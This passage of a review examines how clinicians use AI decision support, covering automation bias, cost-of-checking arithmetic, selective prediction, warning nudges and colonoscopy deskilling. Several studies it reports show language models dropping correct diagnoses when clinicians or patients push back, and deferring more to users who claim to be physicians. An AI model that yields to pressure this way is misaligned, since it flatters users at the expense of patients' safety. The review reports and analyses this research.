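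Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the clinician's right one in 100% of cases, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so in about 27% and 6.5% of cases. To see what a model's agreement is worth, suppose that a doctor and a model disagree, that one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be. If the model switches after hearing her argument, the chance that she is right is

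a / (a + b)

where a is how often the model switches when she is right and b is how often it switches when she is wrong. For GPT-4o this is about 51%, so winning the argument tells her almost nothing. For GPT-5 it is about 81%. But GPT-5 would also reject her correct diagnosis nearly three times out of four.

Models also defer more to users who claim medical expertise. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models abandoned a correct answer for a user's false claim in 7.0% of trials. The odds were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople. Including the correct answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so retrieving the right document may not prevent the problem. *ROUNDS* (2026) likewise found that a wrong diagnosis misled models more when it was attributed to a clinician. Giving a clinician's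 opinion more weight is often sensible, but it makes a model less useful for catching a clinician's mistakes.

Newer models still change their diagnoses when a patient pushes back. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new information. When that diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to something the patient had never mentioned. Mild disagreement that offered no alternative also made models change their diagnoses, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer.

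Three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes when Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. For models that agree easily, Lopez and colleagues also recommend asking for the AI's diagnosis before entering one's own. This keeps the doctor from influencing the model, but she may then anchor on its answer. She could avoid both problems by writing down her own view first and leaving it out of the question.

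### How often the advice could cause harm

Most of these experiments used planted errors or scripted pressure, but *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; preprint revised 2026) used neither. In that test, severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

The test has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants that change details that should not affect the advice. The researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

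In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised a cautious second attempt with preventive drugs and a slower infusion, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. The researchers present this as the weaker answer, but a careful doctor might give the same reasons.

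The error rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, so they do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would be harmed. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Giving no advice would have counted as a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models had. On the other hand, the researchers had added missing details to the cases, which hurried doctors may not do, and every model did worse on the variants.

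Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with the kind of comparison that Qazi and colleagues' trial lacked. Each of 101 general physicians wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with GPT-5.4 scored modestly higher than those written with ordinary references, on a scoring system that rewards completeness. So access to a strong model with no planted errors helped on average, even though the model sometimes makes its own mistakes.

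The physicians left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. When they used the model, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better plans.

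## Why clinicians seldom check AI output, and what has been tried to change that

A physician who sends a model fewer than two messages per case is barely questioning its answers. Checking takes minutes that could go to another patient, and most of what a good system writes is right, so a physician who checks little is not necessarily careless.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays when

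p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the cost of an error that nobody catches, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and c is the verification cost, meaning the time, skill and access needed to check the output against its source. It is simplest to count both costs in minutes of a clinician's time. Nobody can really convert a stroke into minutes, but a doctor who chooses between reading a trial report and seeing her next patient makes a rough conversion of this kind anyway.

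Suppose a missed error is as bad as losing 300 minutes and a check finds 60% of errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check is worth 0.02 × 300 × 0.6 = 3.6 minutes. If 10% are wrong, it is worth 18 minutes. A one-minute check against a drug label is worthwhile at either error rate, but a ten-minute check against a trial report is worthwhile only at the higher one.

The loss from a missed error, L, varies enormously between tasks. A clumsy sentence in a referral letter might take five minutes to sort out, so at a 2% error rate a check is worth about four seconds of the doctor's time. A wrong anticoagulant dose can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. If that is as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, which still seems low, a check is worth 36 minutes. The doctor also spends her own time checking, while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error. She may therefore check less than her patient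 would want, even if she estimates every number correctly.

The formula leaves out the harm that a check can do. A doctor who goes back to the sources may misread one and reject a right answer. If this happens in 1% of the cases where the output was right, and does as much harm as a missed error, the expected loss at a 2% error rate is 0.98 × 0.01 × 300, or about 2.9 minutes. This reduces the value of the check from 3.6 minutes to about 0.7. At a 10% error rate, the same 1% matters little, because the check is still worth more than 15 minutes.

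### Why the error rate is hard to know

The doctor can estimate L from what she knows about the patient, and c from having looked things up before. She has much less information about p, because a published error rate is an average over many questions and her question may be easier or harder than most.

Suppose a tool gets 1% of 900 routine questions wrong and 11% of 100 unusual ones, for an overall error rate of 2%. With the same assumptions as before, a check is worth 1.8 minutes for a routine answer and 19.8 minutes for an unusual one. A doctor who knows only the overall error rate would skip every check that takes five minutes, including those on the unusual answers, which contain 11 of the 20 errors.

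A clinician might decide whether to check AI output by how sure she feels, but AI can raise her confidence without making her more accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

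If errors are rare, a doctor learns little about the tool's error rate from using it for a while. At a 2% error rate, a doctor who checked 100 answers perfectly would have a 13% chance of finding no errors. If her checks caught 60% of errors, she would find one error per 83 checks on average. Physicians typically ask OpenEvidence 37 questions a month, so finding one error would take more than two months of checking every answer, and nearly all of those checks would seem pointless because they found nothing.

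*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, a lapse in attention that makes people least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. So the chance that a check catches an error (d) probably falls along with the error rate (p). If d fell from 60% to 20%, a check at a 2% error rate would be worth 1.2 minutes.

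A more accurate tool can leave fewer uncaught errors even if the doctor catches a smaller share of them. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and the doctor catches 60% of its errors, she misses errors in 4% of its answers. If it is wrong 2% of the time and she catches only 20% of its errors, she misses errors in 1.6% of its answers.

### How often people check when they easily could

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured checking directly. They had 120 students in the last two years of medical school prescribe lists of drugs for fictional patients on a simulated ordering system. Each list contained one drug that could seriously harm the patient, and the students had to leave out only that drug. The screen included a standard Australian drug reference with the information they needed to identify it. In some scenarios,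 software also gave warnings. It flagged the dangerous drug in some of these, and in the others it missed that drug and flagged a safe one instead.

| What the software did | Opened the reference for the drug in question | Made the error after opening it | Made the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
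| Gave no warning about the dangerous drug | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Warned about a safe drug | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The last two rows have the same error rates by coincidence. In the third row the error is prescribing the dangerous drug, and in the fourth it is withholding the safe one.)

When the software gave no alert, students checked about two thirds less than they did without the software. They knew that it could be wrong, had learned how to check it, and had been told to trust the reference if the two disagreed. They also had no time limit and no patient waiting, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Students looked up the drug named in a false alarm about half the time, but when there was no alert, they had nothing on the screen to indicate which drug to doubt.

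Language models show a similar asymmetry. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models audit computer code using notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safeguard existed lowered the models' detection of real security flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false notes that one was missing never significantly lowered their accuracy. In the second case, the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

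Only 54% of the students who opened the reference when the software gave no warning avoided the error, which is close to the 60% assumed above. This figure may overstate how much checking helps, because students who open a reference are probably more careful or already suspect something. But experienced doctors might recognise a dangerous combination faster than students do.

Students prescribed the dangerous drug in 47.1% of scenarios without the software, 8.3% when it warned them correctly and 77.1% when it failed to warn them. At these rates, the software would reduce dangerous prescriptions overall if it failed less than about 56% of the time, and a hospital would then be right to install it despite the drop in checking.

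Clinicians who use language models also tend not to check the answer against its sources. In Verma and colleagues' experiment on heart failure records, physicians with a referenced summary relied on it alone for most questions. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians think aloud as they worked through two complicated hospital cases with a model available. The clinicians used it to look up facts such as a dose or a contraindication in 86% of encounters, and in 70% they scanned the answer for a keyword or number instead of reading it through. One said he was "looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

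These percentages come from at most 24 encounters, so they are only a rough guide. Scanning is also a sensible way to find a dose, but a doctor who stops at the first phrase that agrees with her plan will miss any warning that follows it.

### Verification complexity

Some AI outputs take much more work to check than others. Researchers call this verification complexity, and one way to measure it is to count the pieces of information a person must process to confirm an output is right. A trained reader can check in a few steps whether a heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation, but to check whether a language model has chosen the best antibiotic for a transplant patient, a clinician must weigh kidney function, allergies, drug interactions and the likely bacteria.

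Researchers used to blame over-reliance mainly on multitasking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of several fields, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. That explanation fits a pilot who monitors instruments while flying better than it fits a doctor who is considering a single patient's case and still accepts a wrong answer.

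Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers and reviewed the 40 that met their criteria, rating how hard it was to verify the output in each task. They also found automation bias when people had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and the output was complex to verify. Only six of the 40 papers were about health care, and few tested statistically whether people did worse with automation than without it, so the link between complex verification and automation bias is plausible but not well established.

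The later experiment with medical students fits it only partly. Some scenarios had three drugs to prescribe and others eight, with more patient details to compare. Students who used the reference spent 19.5% of their time reading it in the longer scenarios, compared with 33.6% in the shorter ones. But they opened the entry for the drug in question about as often, and they did not make more automation bias errors. Lyell and Coiera had suggested reducing clinicians' mental load, but students who prescribed the dangerous drug reported a lower load than those who caught it, possibly because they put in less effort. Reducing their load would not necessarily have made them check.

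Verification complexity may help explain why some specialists resist bad advice. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall and more on correct than incorrect advice. Dermatologists assess moles as part of their ordinary work, so checking an AI's reading takes them very little extra effort. Choudhury's participants had to judge treatment decisions from only a short case description. The two groups also differed in training and in the accuracy of their AI, so verification complexity is only one possible reason.

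### Whether explanations help

An explanation could make checking worthwhile by making it quicker or by making errors easier to find. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised vignette study in *JAMA*. They gave 457 US clinicians short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) was responsible.

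For most cases, an AI model supplied its own estimates. Some models were ordinary and others were deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
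| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A biased model's heatmap could highlight parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. This was a clue that something was wrong, but few clinicians seem to have used it.

Heatmaps do little to reduce the work of checking. If one highlights a patch at the base of the left lung, the clinician still has to decide whether that patch shows pneumonia, which takes the same skill as looking for pneumonia without help. Summarizing earlier research, Liu and Gao note that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, it takes seconds to follow a line drawn through a maze and minutes to find the way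 out.

Some medical outputs, like the maze, can be checked quickly. If a tool recommends half the usual dose of apixaban and prints the sentence from the drug label beside it, the doctor can compare that sentence with her patient's age, weight and creatinine in less than a minute. An argument for a diagnosis is harder to check, because judging each step takes nearly as much knowledge as making the diagnosis. This may be why the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound.

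*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which people's reliance on AI stayed the same after developers added explanations or built the tool into the normal workflow. Explanations also take time to read, whether the AI is right or wrong.

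### Answering before the AI does

Reminders to check have seldom worked well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an earlier report on the experiment with medical students, notes that the remedies tested by then, including those focused on verification, had achieved little. Even physicians with 20 hours of training scored lower when given flawed advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

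Another approach is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for the purpose. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then revised them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician.

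Physicians scored 75% before they saw any AI output, 82% after seeing it and revising their answers, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3.0-point difference between the last two scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

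In this trial, deciding first did not improve the physicians' decisions and may have made them worse. But the trial could barely test whether deciding first protects clinicians from bad advice, which is its purpose, because there were no planted errors and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. When advice is that good, people who rely on it more will usually do better. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12, so even good advice sometimes made their answers worse.

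Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, deciding first saves time overall only if it prevents more than 16% to 26% of those errors, and nobody knows whether it does.

Asking clinicians to record an answer before they see the AI's can also make them less likely to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

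The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's proposed diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. For the recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

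The software could prevent this by storing the physician's answer, sending the model only the case and comparing the two answers afterwards. This would take her no extra time beyond writing her answer down. Liu and Gao similarly found, with the code auditors, that telling a model to be sceptical of the notes did not reliably work, but that checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was smaller and not significant.

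Rahdari and colleagues tried a gentler way to make clinicians think first. Seven of their 12 participants could question the model freely. For one case, the other five had to start by writing a note to a specialist, summarising the patient and asking a question, and then give that note to the model. These five read the reply more critically, checking whether it had picked up the main problem and the constraints they had described. One objected to the order of the steps it proposed.

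This is weak evidence, because different people took part in the two versions and the note also gave the model more structured information. Writing the note takes time, though in a real hospital the doctor may need to write one for a human specialist anyway.

### AI that withholds doubtful answers

A system could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. If it withholds the right ones, clinicians never see most of its errors. Developers usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without AI.

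Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They again used cases of acute respiratory failure, but now asked about treatment with antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with an AI model, which gave a separate score for each condition. In three of those six, at least one score was likely to mislead. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score likely to mislead.

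The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was likely to mislead.

| Setting | Right treatment decisions | Treated a condition that was absent | Failed to treat a condition that was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

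Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though each had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or they may have been thinking more about the conditions whose scores they could see. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. But it probably can't explain everything, since missed treatment rose when the scores were hidden and unnecessary treatment did not.

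When the AI abstained, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice, and by 2 among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. A clearer message, such as "pneumonia not assessed", might help, but the experiment tested only one wording.

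The biggest drawback in practice would probably be that the system withholds good advice. Jabbour and colleagues knew the right diagnoses and used them to decide what to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions are wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and withholds 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It would then hide 70 wrong predictions and 180 right ones, so 72% of what it hid would be correct. In those 180 cases, clinicians would go without useful help and might be more likely to miss a treatment than with no AI at all.

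### Warning signals

A system can instead show every answer and indicate how far to trust it. Clinicians may not want that indication to be a percentage. One of Rahdari and colleagues' participants said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence," because it did not correspond to any decision she made. Others called such numbers falsely precise or asked for a plain yes or no.

The same study included reactions to 14 designs for presenting a recommendation. Participants liked tables, cards and diagrams that showed all the relevant factors at once, and disliked designs that hid information behind clicks or zooming. A dashboard that scored each antibiotic on how well it matched the case was among their favourites, so they didn't object to all numbers. Doctors usually have to click to read a cited source, so more of them might read the supporting sentence if it appeared next to the claim.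 But these were opinions about mock-ups, and a design that clinicians like could also make wrong advice easier to accept.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a nudge, a cue that steers people's choices without restricting them. They gave six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians could choose to consult the recommendations, but only half saw the nudge.

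The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. It also gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, the light depended on the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the recommendation. It was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

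Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the same kind of score by 14 points across six cases, so such a nudge might recover about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

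The light gives the doctor an estimate she otherwise lacks of the error rate for the case in front of her. In the invented example with 900 routine and 100 unusual questions, a light that distinguished the two kinds would let her check only the answers to the unusual ones. She would do 100 five-minute checks instead of 1,000, and the answers she checked would still include more than half of the errors.

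The signals may have been more reliable in the trial than they would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so GPT-5.1 was partly judging mistakes it had not made. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the other models may well rate it as correct too. The wrong answer could then get a green light, which might do more harm than showing no light.

The nudge can also do harm, because a red light on a sound recommendation at best wastes a doctor's time on a needless check and at worst leads the doctor to drop the right diagnosis. The 7.6 points combine sound and flawed recommendations, so they do not show how often that happened, and the score does not include the extra time doctors spend on a case after seeing red. If most answers came up orange, which is likely when green requires complete certainty from three models, doctors might soon start to ignore the light.

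## What clinicians learn, and what skills they lose, when AI supplies the judgement

A doctor who doesn't check an AI's recommendation may still find out that it was wrong, because she sees what happens to the patient. Over many cases, she could learn from these outcomes when to distrust the system, but its advice also influences whom she treats, which can leave her with little to compare them with.

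### Learning from how patients fare

Some patients recover without treatment, so a recovery after treatment proves little. A simple measure of whether a drug helps is

ΔP = recovery rate among the treated − recovery rate among the untreated

If 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recover, ΔP is 50 percentage points. If 70% recover either way, it is zero. (The comparison is fair only if the two groups were equally ill to begin with, which is why trials assign treatment at random.)

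Suppose a drug does nothing for an illness from which 70% of people recover anyway. An AI labels 80 of 100 patients as likely to respond to the drug. The doctor treats all 80 and, to be safe, half of the other 20.

| AI's label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to respond | 56 of 80 (70%) | Nobody went untreated | Unknown |
| Unlikely to respond | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 0 |
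| All patients | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 0 |

The doctor has seen 63 people recover after taking the drug, but she has only ten untreated patients to compare them with, which is too few. Even if the drug did nothing, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of those ten would recover, which would make the drug seem to raise the recovery rate by 20 points or more. She has no untreated patients among those labelled likely to respond. She could leave some of them untreated for comparison, but she is unlikely to because she believes the drug works.

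In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. They recruited 223 people online who said they were physicians, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. A fictitious AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

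The labels were meaningless and had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated ΔP, the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, as the correct rating.

| | Drug works (right answer 50) | Drug does nothing (right answer 0) |
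|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients whom physicians treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Physicians in both experiments treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug had a substantial benefit. In the first, the drug did work, but physicians didn't give it to 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients, which meant about 22 fewer recoveries per 100 such patients than if they had treated everyone. Some of those patients had to go untreated for physicians to find out whether the drug worked.

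A shortage of untreated patients cannot explain the ratings in the second experiment. The average physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated. A careful comparison using that many untreated patients could have been wrong by about 23 points in either direction, but not by 47 or 68. The physicians could also have tested the labels by comparing treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

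In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported roughly that figure and ignored the untreated patients, which would explain why a working drug and a useless one received nearly the same rating. It would not explain the lower ratings for "low sensitivity" patients, who did just as well on the drug, so the labels must also have influenced the ratings.

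The experiments do not show that labels from an AI are more misleading than labels from a person, because they had no group with human labels. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as coming from an AI. Physicians' general attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

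Following the labels may also have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think that the AI was untested, and normally work with validated classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that this may explain the treatment decisions, but they argue that the ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. The size of the error in the second experiment supports this argument.

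Doctors usually get less feedback in real practice than they did in this task. Outcomes can take years to appear, and patients may go elsewhere for care. If the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation bleeds on the wrong dose of apixaban, her doctor cannot tell whether she would also have bled on the right dose.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

AI might also weaken the abilities that clinicians need when it is absent or wrong. Deskilling means losing an ability by letting a machine do the task instead. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

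Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

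The doctors probably missed mostly small growths. They found 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too low to rule out a modest change.

All four centres introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But those figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the total workload may have risen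 much less. A change in the patients seems a more likely explanation. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results with AI also suggest causes other than deskilling. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients had stayed the same and AI had helped as usual, the rate with AI should have been around 36%. Deskilling could still explain part of the shortfall if doctors had begun to search less carefully even when they used AI.

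Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell further at centres where they were high at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain this. Sánchez calls the result a signal from a single before-and-after study.

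Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was running. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark the screen may search less actively without it. Patients are worse off either way, but a doctor can presumably correct a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

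*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
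|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced; adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced; polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced; polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The trial could have missed a small loss, but probably not one as large as in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

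Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's senior researchers, suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be consistent with a change of habit. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be where the Polish doctors' performance declined.

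A Japanese hospital kept using AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, a situation closer to the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates even improved in those rooms, though over three years they could have improved for other reasons.

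A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different problem in the same data. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. This is possible, but it would be surprising if the AI's marks on small polyps made doctors overlook half of all cancers. The study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed in ways that the researchers' matching did not remove.

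Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies allows a partial test. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared US Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly assigned to receive AI devices with facilities that were not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without them, according to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The study's devices could not have deskilled doctors at facilities that never received them, so the benefit of about five points is probably real. It is smaller than the eight points found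 in earlier trials, which may mean that Budzyń and colleagues are partly right, or only that busy doctors don't always switch the device on.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

An experienced doctor who loses a skill can compare her results with earlier ones, and can probably regain the skill through practice. A trainee who never acquired it would have to learn it for the first time, and she has no earlier results to compare with, so before-and-after studies such as the Polish one cannot detect her problem.

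In a *JAMA* viewpoint of 7 May 2026 subtitled "No Struggle, No Mastery", Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Daniel West argued that trainees become experts by doing the hard thinking themselves. *No Struggle, No Doctor* (2026) describes how AI now summarises data, interprets findings, and proposes diagnoses and treatments, so a trainee can skip much of that work. A trainee who decides that a breathless man has pneumonia, and discovers the next morning that he has heart failure, will probably remember the swollen ankles she overlooked. If an AI suggests heart failure at the outset, she may learn less, but the man gets the right treatment sooner, so her teachers cannot simply choose what is better for her.

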